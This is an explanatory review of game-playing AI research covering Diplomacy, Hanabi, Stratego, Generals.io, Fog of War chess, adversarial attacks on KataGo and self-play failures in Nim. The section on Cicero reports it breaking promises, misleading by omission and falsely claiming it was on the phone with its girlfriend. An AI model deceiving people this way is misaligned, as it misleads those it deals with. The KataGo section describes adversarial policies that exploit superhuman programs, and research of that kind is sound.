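In no-press Diplomacy, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that network. With λ = 0.001 it beat search without an anchor on both measures. DORA's most likely order matched the human one only 29% of the time. Jacob and colleagues found a similar effect in chess and Go, where the PUCT rule pulls Monte Carlo tree search towards its priors. When the priors came from human games, a short search made the program much stronger and slightly better at predicting people's moves. In chess, its accuracy for players rated around 1900 rose from 53.2% to 54.3%.

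### Diplodocus

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used piKL in DORA's self-play training and kept the human anchor fixed throughout. Their program, Diplodocus, also replaces the single λ with a range of values. When it predicts the other players' moves, it samples a new λ at each iteration to represent players ranging from those who follow habit to those who calculate closely. It chooses its own orders with a low λ, since the others do not know what type of player it is. Its play is therefore close to a best response to a varied human population.

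The team ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six humans and one program. The humans knew that one player was a program but not which one. They earned an hourly wage instead of prizes, to discourage collusion. Four programs played 50 games each. The Elo ranking includes the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Player | Rank | Average score | Standard error |
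|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4% |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% | 6% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Best response to the imitation network | 6 | 23% | 4% |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3% |

The two versions of Diplodocus differ in how closely they stuck to human play in training. The standard errors are too large for the tournament to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than the program in sixth place, as the team acknowledges. The evidence that it is better than DORA is much stronger. DORA used the same kind of network and search, so the main difference was that Diplodocus was trained to stay close to human play. Three expert players who judged the games without knowing which program was which all picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

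### Cicero

Full Diplomacy adds negotiation, and nothing in self-play alone would lead a program to negotiate in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which Meta built by combining a language model with a piKL planner. The language model had 2.7 billion parameters and learned from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 online games.

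The "intent", a set of planned orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to, connects the two parts. To label the human messages with intents, the team trained a model on games in which players seemed to have been truthful, and used it to predict, for every message, which orders the two players would give if the conversation ended there. The players' actual orders would have been poor labels, because people lie and change their minds. The language model then learned to write messages that fit the predicted orders.

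During a game, Cicero goes through these steps:

1. An imitation model predicts each player's orders from the board and the conversation so far, which makes the anchor policy depend on what people have written.
2. piKL adjusts the predictions for what would benefit each player, and Cicero picks its own best orders in reply.
3. The intent combines those orders with orders for the recipient. From the orders the recipient is fairly likely to give, Cicero picks the ones that help it most.
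4. The language model writes candidate messages that fit the intent.
5. Filters remove messages that are nonsense, that contradict the intent, or that would lower Cicero's expected score.

Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message. If England offers to withdraw its fleet, the imitation model gives a withdrawal a higher probability, but piKL still predicts some chance of an attack if attacking would benefit England much more. In tests on 126 game situations, experts judged that 93% of Cicero's messages fitted its plan, compared with 76% for a language model without access to the board or the intents.

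Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. Each turn allowed five minutes of negotiation. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes, and that longer negotiations would be harder for it.

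### Did Cicero deceive its opponents?

The team wrote that planning had made Cicero's messages "largely honest and helpful". Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues disagreed in a 2023 survey of deception by AI systems. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, told England that it would defend England there, and then reported to Germany that England believed it. In another, a player asked Cicero where it had been after it was offline for ten minutes, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The league's players had not been told they were playing with a program.

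The two sides are partly describing different things. Cicero's messages are meant to match its current planned orders, but earlier promises do little to constrain it. When choosing orders, Cicero adds λ·log τ to the value of each option, where τ is the probability that a person would give those orders after the same conversation and λ is 0.003. If people break a promise 100 times less often than they keep it, the penalty for breaking it is 0.003 × log 100, or about 1.4 percentage points of expected score. Cicero does better by breaking the promise if it expects to gain more than that. The last filter also blocks many messages that would reveal an attack, so Cicero can mislead an opponent by omission.

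This explains broken promises and silence, but not a false statement about orders already planned, as the North Sea promise seems to have been. In that case, the system failed to make its message match its plan. The team reports that such contradictions occurred occasionally and that its filter for them caught 65% in a test. Cicero's opponents ended up with false beliefs that benefited it, which did not require Cicero to have a goal of deceiving them. The critics have the better case about what happened in the games, although human players also lie as a normal part of Diplomacy.

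### Learning the conventions of actual partners

The piKL approach also works in Hanabi. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes an agent that models people of different skill levels by varying λ, then trains a best response to them that is anchored to an imitation of human play.

Partners can also agree on conventions in advance, as many Hanabi players do with a published set called the H-Group conventions. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave language models the rules of Hanabi and two hours to write a program that would play well with strangers. The models could test their programs only in self-play. In some runs, the models also received a description of the basic H-Group conventions. The finished programs played without help from the language models.

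The team tested them with outside partners, which were bots trained on human games and a hand-written bot that follows the H-Group conventions. A game in which the players lose all three lives scores 0 here, so these scores are not comparable with those of the board game club.

| Agent | Own copy | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | H-Group bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with PPO | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
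| The same, with a large bonus for randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, given the conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Self-play guided by a program from GPT-6 Astra | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The second row shows that cross-play within one method can be a poor guide to play with other partners. Separate runs played together almost perfectly, yet they did worse with the bots trained on human games than ordinary self-play did. The agent in the last row trains by self-play with an added penalty for departing from the play of a program written to the H-Group conventions, much as piKL penalizes departures from human play. Its score with its own copy barely dropped, and it scored more than 16 points higher with the H-Group bot than the other self-play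 agents did. That bot scores only 21.1 with itself.

Claude's program did fairly well with the H-Group bot even without the description, and the models could describe much of the H-Group system when asked. Language models may share conventions because they have learned from similar text. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of this in Hanabi teams that mixed two language models. These teams scored between the two models' self-play results, whereas mixed teams of reinforcement learning agents usually score much worse than either agent does in self-play.

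An agent in a general-sum game therefore needs a model of the other players it will meet, because computing an equilibrium does not show which one they are playing. The model can come from a written convention or from records of past play. Cicero's team, for example, had records of 125,261 games from the website where Cicero later competed. A seller whose pricing program has trained only against a copy of itself has no such record of an unfamiliar rival.

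## Self-play with large amounts of hidden information, from 2022

Poker programs such as DeepStack and ReBeL compute a value for each of the 1,326 hands a player can hold. In the board game Stratego, a player can arrange her pieces in more than 10³³ ways, too many for any computer to value individually. DeepMind's program DeepNash reached the level of human experts in 2022 by learning through self-play, without search. Three years later Ataraxos, built by a university team, beat the most successful player in the game's history by a wide margin. Unlike DeepNash, it used search, with a small random sample of the possible arrangements.

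In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on her side of a 10×10 board, including a Flag, several Bombs and soldiers of different ranks. Players take turns moving one piece. Moving onto an enemy piece starts a battle, which reveals both pieces and removes the lower-ranked one. Capturing the enemy Flag wins the game. A piece's behaviour also gives away information, so good players bluff by moving weak pieces as if they were strong ones.

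### Regularized Nash dynamics

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD), the method behind DeepNash. R-NaD is meant to stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies.

They explain it with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 point if the coins match, and the other player wins 1 point if they differ. At equilibrium, both show heads half the time. Ordinary learning circles around that point. When the matcher favours heads, the other player shifts to tails, so the matcher shifts to tails too, and so on. R-NaD breaks the circle in three steps:

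1. Give each player a reference policy and change the rewards. A player who takes action a with probability π(a) pays η·log(π(a)/ρ(a)) to her opponent, where ρ(a) is the reference probability and η is a constant. (If the amount is negative, she receives it.)
2. Train both players on the changed game until their policies stop moving.
3. Make those policies the new references, and go back to step 1.

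The changed game is still zero-sum, because any amount taken from one player's payoff is added to the other's. The policies come to rest when each player's probability for action a is proportional to ρ(a)·e^(Q(a)/η), where ρ is the player's reference policy and Q(a) is the action's average payoff against the other player. The Diplomacy method piKL uses the same expression, with a policy learned from humans as the reference. For η = 0.2 and references that both start at 99.9% heads, Perolat and colleagues give the first resting point, and the later ones can be calculated from the formula.

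| Resting point | Matcher shows heads | Other player shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% |
| 2 | 47.2% | 38.7% |
| 3 | 47.7% | 50.1% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 50.5% |

The penalty grows as a policy moves away from its reference, and it damps the policy's motion as friction damps a pendulum. In an idealized version of the training, the distance to the resting point (measured by a type of Kullback–Leibler divergence) shrinks exponentially at a rate of at least η. With η = 0.2, at most 14% of it remains after 10 units of time. Without the penalty, the distance need not shrink, and the policies can circle forever.

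The resting point is not an equilibrium of the original game, because the reference shifts it away. Replacing the reference fixes this, since each new resting point is closer to the equilibrium than the last. A larger η makes step 2 faster and steadier but keeps the policies closer to the reference, so the method needs more rounds.

### DeepNash against programs and people

DeepNash applies these steps with a neural network that learns where to place the pieces and how to move them. The network only approximates each resting point, so the proof does not guarantee that DeepNash plays an equilibrium of Stratego. Nobody can check whether it does by computing a best response, because Stratego, like Go, is too large.

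DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier Stratego programs. In April 2022 it played 50 ranked games against people on the website Gravon and won 42, which put it third in the site's rankings for the year and for all time. In one of these games it had lost two strong pieces, but most of the opponent's strongest pieces had been revealed while its own were still hidden. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won. In another game it chased a high-ranking piece with a low-ranking Scout. The opponent mistook the Scout for the highest piece, attacked it with the Spy, the only piece that can capture the highest, and lost the Spy.

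These results are weaker than the ranking suggests. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and that its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also did not know they were playing a program with a fixed policy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota and colleagues built the rival program Ataraxos, so they had an interest in making this case, but the championship record supports them. DeepNash played at a strong expert level but was not superhuman, and Perolat and colleagues claim only expert level.

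### Did the specialized methods help?

R-NaD is one of several algorithms that researchers designed to keep self-play from cycling. Rudolph and colleagues, whose comparison found tuned policy gradient methods such as PPO at least as good as the alternatives, included R-NaD among the seven algorithms. It came close to the generic methods in some games and usually did worse. Their explanation starts from magnetic mirror descent, a simple policy gradient method that chooses each new policy π to maximize

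Σ π(a)·q(a) − α·D(π, ρ) − (1/η)·D(π, π_old)

Here q(a) is the estimated value of action a, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ρ is a reference policy that usually plays at random, and π_old is the policy before the update. The number α sets how strongly the policy is pulled towards the reference, and η is now the size of the update. The rule therefore moves the policy towards higher payoffs, keeps some randomness and avoids sudden changes. PPO does the same in slightly different ways, so Rudolph and colleagues expected it to work too if the reward for randomness was large enough.

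Earlier comparisons could not settle the question. Many measured exploitability only in tiny games such as Leduc hold'em, where a program meets the same few situations repeatedly and can learn a precise answer for each. Others matched programs against each other in large games, where results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The five games that Rudolph and colleagues used are between these in size, and their code computes exact exploitability in 30 to 90 seconds. Sokota, who worked on both projects, says in MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) that the weakness of the specialized algorithms went unnoticed partly because nobody had done this engineering.

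The researchers expected the specialized algorithms to lose, which could have biased their tuning, so they took most of the code from outside libraries and gave every algorithm the same network size. They also reran the best settings with new random seeds to avoid mistaking a lucky run for a good algorithm. These precautions make the result fairly convincing for games of this size. Four of the nine authors then tested the approach on Stratego.

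### How Ataraxos learns

Ataraxos has one network that places the pieces and another that moves them, and both learn from games against the current version of the program. Unlike DeepNash, it never replaces its reference policy, which picks a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it. Instead, the penalty for departing from that policy and the size of the updates both shrink during training.

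The size of the updates and the strength of the penalty have to shrink together. Large updates with a weak penalty bring back the cycling. Small updates are stable but slow, and a strong penalty that never fades leaves the policy too random to play well. In round n, the penalty for the move network has a weight of 0.05/n^0.3, which falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.006 after 1,000 rounds and 0.002 at the end, after about 42,000. The learning rate, which controls the size of the updates, stays constant for roughly the first 2,300 rounds and falls to a twentieth of its initial value by round 35,000. When the team let the penalty fade too fast, the program improved quickly at first, then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

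Ataraxos also trained on only the most informative quarter of its moves, those that turned out much better or worse than expected. This made each round about 2.5 times faster.

Training Ataraxos took 16 graphics processors one week, and the network described below took another 4 processors four days. Sokota and colleagues put the total cost at under $8,000, and estimate that training DeepNash would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. Ataraxos learned from about 160 million games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

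### One more update before each move

When DeepMind (2022) announced DeepNash, it said game tree search did not scale well enough for Stratego. Ataraxos avoids this problem by sampling the hidden pieces and making one small improvement to its policy, instead of solving for an equilibrium.

1. A belief network looks at what the player can see and generates likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. It learned to do this from self-play games, in which the true identities are available.
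2. For each legal move, the program plays the game forward from the sampled positions for 40 moves, with the move network choosing for both sides. It plays about 1,000 such continuations in total.
3. The network estimates the value of each final position, and the program averages these into a value q(a) for each move.
4. The program applies the magnetic mirror descent rule once, for this decision only, and picks its move at random from the updated policy.

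The rule has an exact solution. Let π(a) be the move network's probability for a move and ρ(a) the reference probability. The new probability is proportional to

(e^(q(a)) · ρ(a)^α · π(a)^β)^(1/(α+β))

with α = 0.002 and β = 0.02. Suppose there are three moves and the reference treats them equally.

| Move | Network's probability | Estimated value | Probability after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.10 | 50.4% |
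| B | 25% | 0.12 | 49.1% |
| C | 5% | 0.05 | 0.5% |

Values run from −1 to 1, so B's lead of 0.02 over A is one percentage point in the chance of winning. The search nearly doubles the probability of playing B but still plays A half the time. A program that chose the option with the highest value would always play B, and its opponents could learn to expect it.

Staying close to the network's policy was essential. The team rated the program with several versions of the search and without any search.

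| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Full search, about 1.3 seconds per move | 2,218 |
| Shorter continuations and fewer of them, 0.26 seconds per move | 2,169 |
| Beliefs that assume the opponent plays at random | 2,148 |
| No search | 2,095 |
| Search without the pull towards the network's policy (β = 0) | 1,733 |

Without that pull, the search finds moves that work only against the network's usual play, and it plays far worse than the network does without search. The method makes only one update per decision, so beyond some point extra search time cannot help.

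### Ataraxos against the champions

In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. The team also paid him extra for every win and draw. Visitors to that year's world championship then played 40 games against the program and won 2.

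A margin of this size against the best player is strong evidence that Ataraxos is superhuman in the everyday sense. The match is much weaker evidence about how exploitable Ataraxos is, because one person looking for weaknesses for three weeks is a less demanding test than an adversary trained on millions of games.

The team used the same design for three more games. Barrage Stratego has 8 pieces per side instead of 40. The first version had no search because the belief network was still in training. The team later added search for a second match with Niemeijer.

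| Opponent in Barrage (world rank) | Version | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg (4) | No search | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot (3) | No search | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | No search | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | With search | 31 | 14 | 5 |

In Hanabi, where all players cooperate, Ataraxos set new records for teams of two to five, with average scores between 24.4 and 24.9 out of 25. Search helped most in five-player games, where the share of perfect scores rose from 27% to 58% when all five players used it. The teams consisted of copies of the program, so these scores are weak evidence of how well it would play with strangers. In dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, Ataraxos beat the best earlier program by 0.199 points per game, with a standard error of 0.015. Without search, it won by 0.152 points per game.

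### Generals.io with plain self-play

In Generals.io, two players move armies simultaneously on a grid, and each tries to capture the other's base, called the general. Each player sees only the area near their own territory, plus a running total of both sides' land and troops. Straka and colleagues trained their agent for seven days on four graphics processors. They used PPO with a bonus for randomness, and the only reward was for winning or losing.

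Untrained agents play at random and rarely find each other's generals, so training first placed the generals 2 to 6 steps apart and gradually widened the gap to the normal 17 or more. Like Ataraxos, the finished agent uses a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last 1,000 rounds of training. Once training was well under way, the averaged network was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest one.

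The agent played on the game's public ladder for two months and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. The first result is clear, but the second is only modest evidence that the agent was stronger, since an equal player would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time. The best human still won a quarter of the games, so the agent's superhuman play is less dominant than superhuman play in chess.

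The agent has no separate belief network, but an attention head in its policy network seems to track where the hidden general might be. The head gives different parts of the map more or less weight. In self-play games where the two sides had met but the general was still out of sight, the area with the most weight was the general's or a neighbouring one 79% of the time, compared with 12% for a random guess.

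### Obscuro: search with almost no learning

Fog of War chess is chess in which a player sees only the squares her pieces can move to and wins by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a program for this game that relies almost entirely on search during play.

The obstacle is common knowledge, meaning what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on. A poker program reasons about every situation that common knowledge allows, which is at most about 1.6 million in two-player hold'em. In Fog of War chess the number can reach 10¹⁸, and two positions may be linked only by nine steps of "I think that you think". The player herself, however, can usually narrow the real position down to at most a million. Obscuro uses this at each turn:

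1. It keeps a list of all positions that fit what it has seen and samples up to a few hundred of them.
2. It adds these to the game tree saved from its previous move. It then drops every position that it knows the opponent knows it has ruled out, on the assumption that such distant reasoning rarely matters.
3. It finds an approximate equilibrium of this small game with a fast relative of counterfactual regret minimization.
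4. It extends the tree where play is likely to go, and the ordinary chess engine Stockfish evaluates the new positions as if there were no fog.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until its time runs out, then picks at random among at most three moves.

Obscuro can bluff because it does not assume that the opponent sees everything. Because step 2 drops positions, the result is not guaranteed to be an equilibrium, but the method works well in practice. Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of varied strength, then beat the top-ranked player 16–4, all on ordinary consumer hardware. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish with a crude count of pieces and visible squares, the weaker version still scored 55% against the best earlier program, so the search accounts for much of the strength. The full Obscuro scored 82% against that weaker version, so it also gains a lot from an evaluation function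 that already existed for chess. Stratego has no such engine, and it has far too many possible arrangements to list.

### Fast simulators and fixed payoffs

All of these programs depend on exact rules that a computer can run quickly. DeepNash needed billions of games, and Ataraxos learned cheaply partly because its team wrote a simulator that runs millions of moves per second. The Generals.io simulator reaches 42.8 million turns per second on one graphics processor when the moves are random. Obscuro trains on no games, but its search still has to know exactly which position follows each move. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model* (2025) describes a program that searches in a learned model of a hidden-information game, so the search does not need the exact rules. The program won up to 80% of its games against R-NaD. Learning such a model still takes many games.

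The payoffs in Stratego are also fixed and known. A win is worth the same throughout training, whoever the opponent is, whereas a shop's profit from a given price depends on its customers and its rivals' costs, both of which can change while it is learning. Hidden information is easier to handle in Stratego, too. Both armies contain the same 40 pieces, and the simulator can always supply the true arrangement to train the belief network. A shop may never find out what its rival pays its suppliers.

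Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, suggests business negotiations and cybersecurity as possible uses for Ataraxos. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators. For a negotiation, that would mean simulating the other party, including what they want.

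## How superhuman programs still lose, from 2022

People who play against a program test it only in the kinds of position they think of creating. Since 2022, researchers have also tested programs by training an adversary to beat one particular program. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, can lose almost every game to an adversary that amateurs beat. Other researchers have tested programs on games such as Nim, where a simple calculation gives the perfect move in every position.

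### An adversary trained to beat KataGo

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues describe the attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They froze a copy of KataGo, the victim, and trained a second network, the adversary, with a modified version of AlphaZero's loop:

1. The adversary starts from random weights, plays games against the victim and learns only from its own moves.
2. Its tree search uses the PUCT rule on its own turns. On the victim's turns, it draws a move from the probabilities that the victim's network gives.
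3. The victim starts as an early, weak version of KataGo. Once the adversary wins often enough, the team replaces the victim with a later version, and then gives it more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent plays the way AlphaZero does, so it avoids a move that has a good refutation. The adversary's search will play that move if KataGo is likely to miss the refutation. The adversary can query KataGo's network on any position but cannot see its weights.

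Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. A Go game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules in these games, every stone still on the board counts as alive. KataGo would pass while its territory still contained enemy stones that it could have captured. The adversary would then pass too, and KataGo would get no points for that territory. A person might pass in the same position, because human players agree afterwards on which stones are dead. The team added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, so the team trained another one against the repaired program.

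The new adversary found a more serious weakness. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group in a ring around some of the adversary's stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

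| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. With ten million, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost most of its games against the adversary, though the margin of error over 50 games is more than 10 percentage points. The adversary used 600 visits, and more did not help. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

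The adversary is so weak at Go that even novices could beat it when the team put it on the KGS server for a month. It has learned little besides how to set this trap. It also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never played. Those rates are low, but a player this weak would normally never beat either program.

A person can use the same trap. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran on KGS. The expert even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. The expert also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move, and other players have since beaten FineArt, Sai and other Go programs in the same way. The weakness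 therefore does not depend on the adversary's unusual access to KataGo's network.

A copy of AlphaZero had a similar problem to KataGo's. Wang and colleagues report that Finbarr Timbers and colleagues, working at the same time, trained an adversary that won 90% of its Go games against the copy when the copy did not search, and 65% when the copy used 800 visits.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

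Tseng and colleagues studied this defence and two others. They trained new attackers against each defended program, because a program that beats an old attack may still lose to a new one.

The first networks attacked came from Wu's continuing training, which by then included more attack positions. The original adversary never beat them, but after retraining with 8% of the computing used for the defence, it won 92% of its games with a slightly different ring. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness. KataGo would needlessly let the attacker capture two stones in positions where KataGo needed to capture one back. Go's rule against repeating an earlier position forbade the recapture, and a dead group of the attacker's came back to life. The mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives the illegal moves as part of its input.

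The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round the team trained the defender until it reliably beat the latest attacker, then retrained the attacker until it could win again or reached its computing limit. The defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. It learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time with 256 visits, and it kept beating the older ones. The team then trained an attacker that had not taken part in the arms race. This attacker won 81% of its games against the final defender at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% as much computing as the defender.

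The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Wu had suggested that a convolutional network might learn to judge whether a group is safe using a local test that fails on very large groups. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The team trained theirs by self-play until, by their estimate, it reached the level of top humans with 32,768 visits per move. It won two of three games against professionals, but a retrained version of the original adversary beat it 78% of the time.

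| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Two-stone attacker | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 network | Attacker using a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
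| Nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The fresh attacker almost stopped winning when the nine-round defender searched more, whereas the original adversary had kept winning however much the undefended KataGo searched. But none of the defences made KataGo as hard to trick as a human. People see the rings in these attacks as much alike and find them about equally easy to handle.

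### Why self-play leaves the weakness in place

Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely cause. A program that plays only against an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way may explore too little. It can settle on a way of judging whether groups are safe that works in its own games but fails on rings. Neither side tries to capture rings, so nothing corrects the mistake. Tesauro had the same worry about self-play in games without dice.

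Too little exploration cannot be the whole explanation, because the nine-round defender saw ring attacks in a large share of its training games and still lost to rings with a slightly different interior. A beginner can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation. The networks seem to learn each kind of ring separately rather than what the rings have in common. Tseng and colleagues also name two gaps, poor generalization and a lack of variety in training. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

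Attempts to fix it have continued. In February 2024 Wu added positions from two of the new attackers to KataGo's training, but the attacker with the larger ring then won most of its games against the May 2024 network. Another team built a network that mixes convolutional layers with a transformer, which was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable. KataGo now supports transformers too, which play better for the same amount of computing, but a lack of playing strength was not why these attacks succeeded.

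Tseng and colleagues suggest reducing the computing needed to train attackers, so that a defender can learn from many more of them. In their arms race, the attackers used 18 times as much computing as the defenders. They also suggest the regularized method behind DeepNash, population methods such as PSRO, and programs that keep adapting while under attack. The nine rounds of the arms race already resembled a small league with a single exploiter, so a population would probably need to produce more varied attacks to do much better.

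### Nim

Nobody knows perfect play on a full-size Go board, so researchers can find a Go program's mistakes only by beating it or by using a stronger program. In Nim, they can check every move. Players take turns removing any number of matches from one pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. To find the right move, write each pile in binary and count the 1s in each column. With piles of 3, 4 and 5:

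| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The player to move can win if any column has an odd count, by making every count even. Here her only winning move out of 12 is to take two matches from the pile of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5. Her opponent must then change one pile, which makes at least one count odd, and she can make them all even again each turn until she takes the last match. If the pile of 5 had held 7 matches, every count would have been even at the start and she would have lost to a perfect opponent.

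In *Impartial Games* (2022), Bei Zhou and Søren Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, a game played with rows of matches. Nim is impartial, meaning that both players choose from the same moves, unlike in chess, where each player has her own pieces. The program could learn small boards. As the researchers added rows, it played worse and its predictions got closer to random guessing, according to a summary by Queen Mary University of London, where Riis works. Adjusting the training settings made little difference.

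The difficulty comes partly from the parity rule, which is hard for neural networks to learn, and partly from the way AlphaZero learns. Its loop needs a first value estimate that is slightly better than chance, so that the search can improve on the policy and the results can improve the estimate. In chess, even a rough count of pieces provides this, and a player who cannot see one corner of the board can still make a fair guess about who is winning. But hiding a single pile in Nim leaves a player with no idea which move wins. A small error in the network's reading of the board therefore makes its estimate nearly worthless, and the loop cannot start improving.

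Giving the network more information can help. *NIM*, an interactive demonstration from Queen Mary University of London, compares a network that receives only the current piles with one that also receives the previous position. The first stays close to chance, while the second can learn a simpler task. If the counts were all even a move ago, it only has to identify what the opponent's move changed and undo that change in another pile, without calculating parity for the whole board.

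### Connect Four and Chomp

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu tested AlphaZero-style programs on two more games whose best moves they could look up. In Connect Four, players have their own pieces, as in chess, and drop them into columns to try to line up four. Chomp is an impartial game played on a rectangular chocolate bar. Players take turns picking a square and removing it along with everything above it and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner square loses.

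The program played both games strongly but not perfectly. In Connect Four it strayed from the best line of play, and in Chomp it often failed to leave its opponent in a losing position when it could have. Showing the network earlier positions, which helps in Nim, was not enough to close the gap in Chomp. Kong and colleagues then trained the network to match the perfect moves as well. After that, the program played perfect games on a 10×11 Chomp board and nearly did so on a 9×10 one. In Connect Four it still made mistakes, but the first one came later.

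That remedy requires knowing the answers in advance, so nobody could use it for Go. The results from Nim and Chomp do not carry over directly to Go or chess, where approximate judgement is much more useful. The Connect Four result is more relevant, since it is the same general kind of game as chess but much smaller. If self-play leaves mistakes in Connect Four, it has presumably left many in Go.

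### Shin Jin-seo's match with two stones

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1, starting each game with two handicap stones. According to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and was not allowed to calculate during Shin's turns.

Shin lost the first game badly. In the second, according to the newspaper Yangcheng Wanbao (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026), he chose an opening with a long standard sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He thought at one stage that he was going to lose, but won by 4.5 points. In the third game he avoided fights, kept his early lead and won by 11.5 points.

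The result gives a rough measure of the gap between the best human and KataGo. In 2015 the strongest programs needed about four stones for an even chance against a top professional. In 2026 the strongest professional had a real chance against KataGo with two stones and far more thinking time. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that these terms were meant to give roughly equal chances, because humans cannot compete with KataGo on even terms. KataGo had won most of its earlier two-stone games against professionals, and many in the Go world had expected Shin to win at most one game.

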